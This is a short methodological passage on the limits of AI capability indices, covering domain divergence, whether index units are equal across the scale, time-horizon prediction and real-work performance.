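This method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. Gains in mathematics can therefore raise an overall index while hacking improves more slowly, or the reverse, so a forecaster interested in one dangerous capability needs a narrower index.

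Measuring acceleration also requires assuming that every unit represents the same amount of improvement. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a ten-point gain on an AI index is the same improvement at every starting score. If successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks steady. Squaring those scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress appear to accelerate.

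This weakens claims such as METR's finding that Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. It matters less for scoring a forecast of the index itself, because the forecast and the outcome use the same units.

An index can also help estimate a time horizon that evaluators have not yet measured. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, April 2026) used 14 earlier reasoning models to convert index scores into time horizons and predicted 16 hours for Mythos Preview. METR later estimated at least 16 hours. The match is encouraging, but METR's interval was so wide that it would also have included predictions of 9 or 50 hours.

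A high index score doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for its employees.
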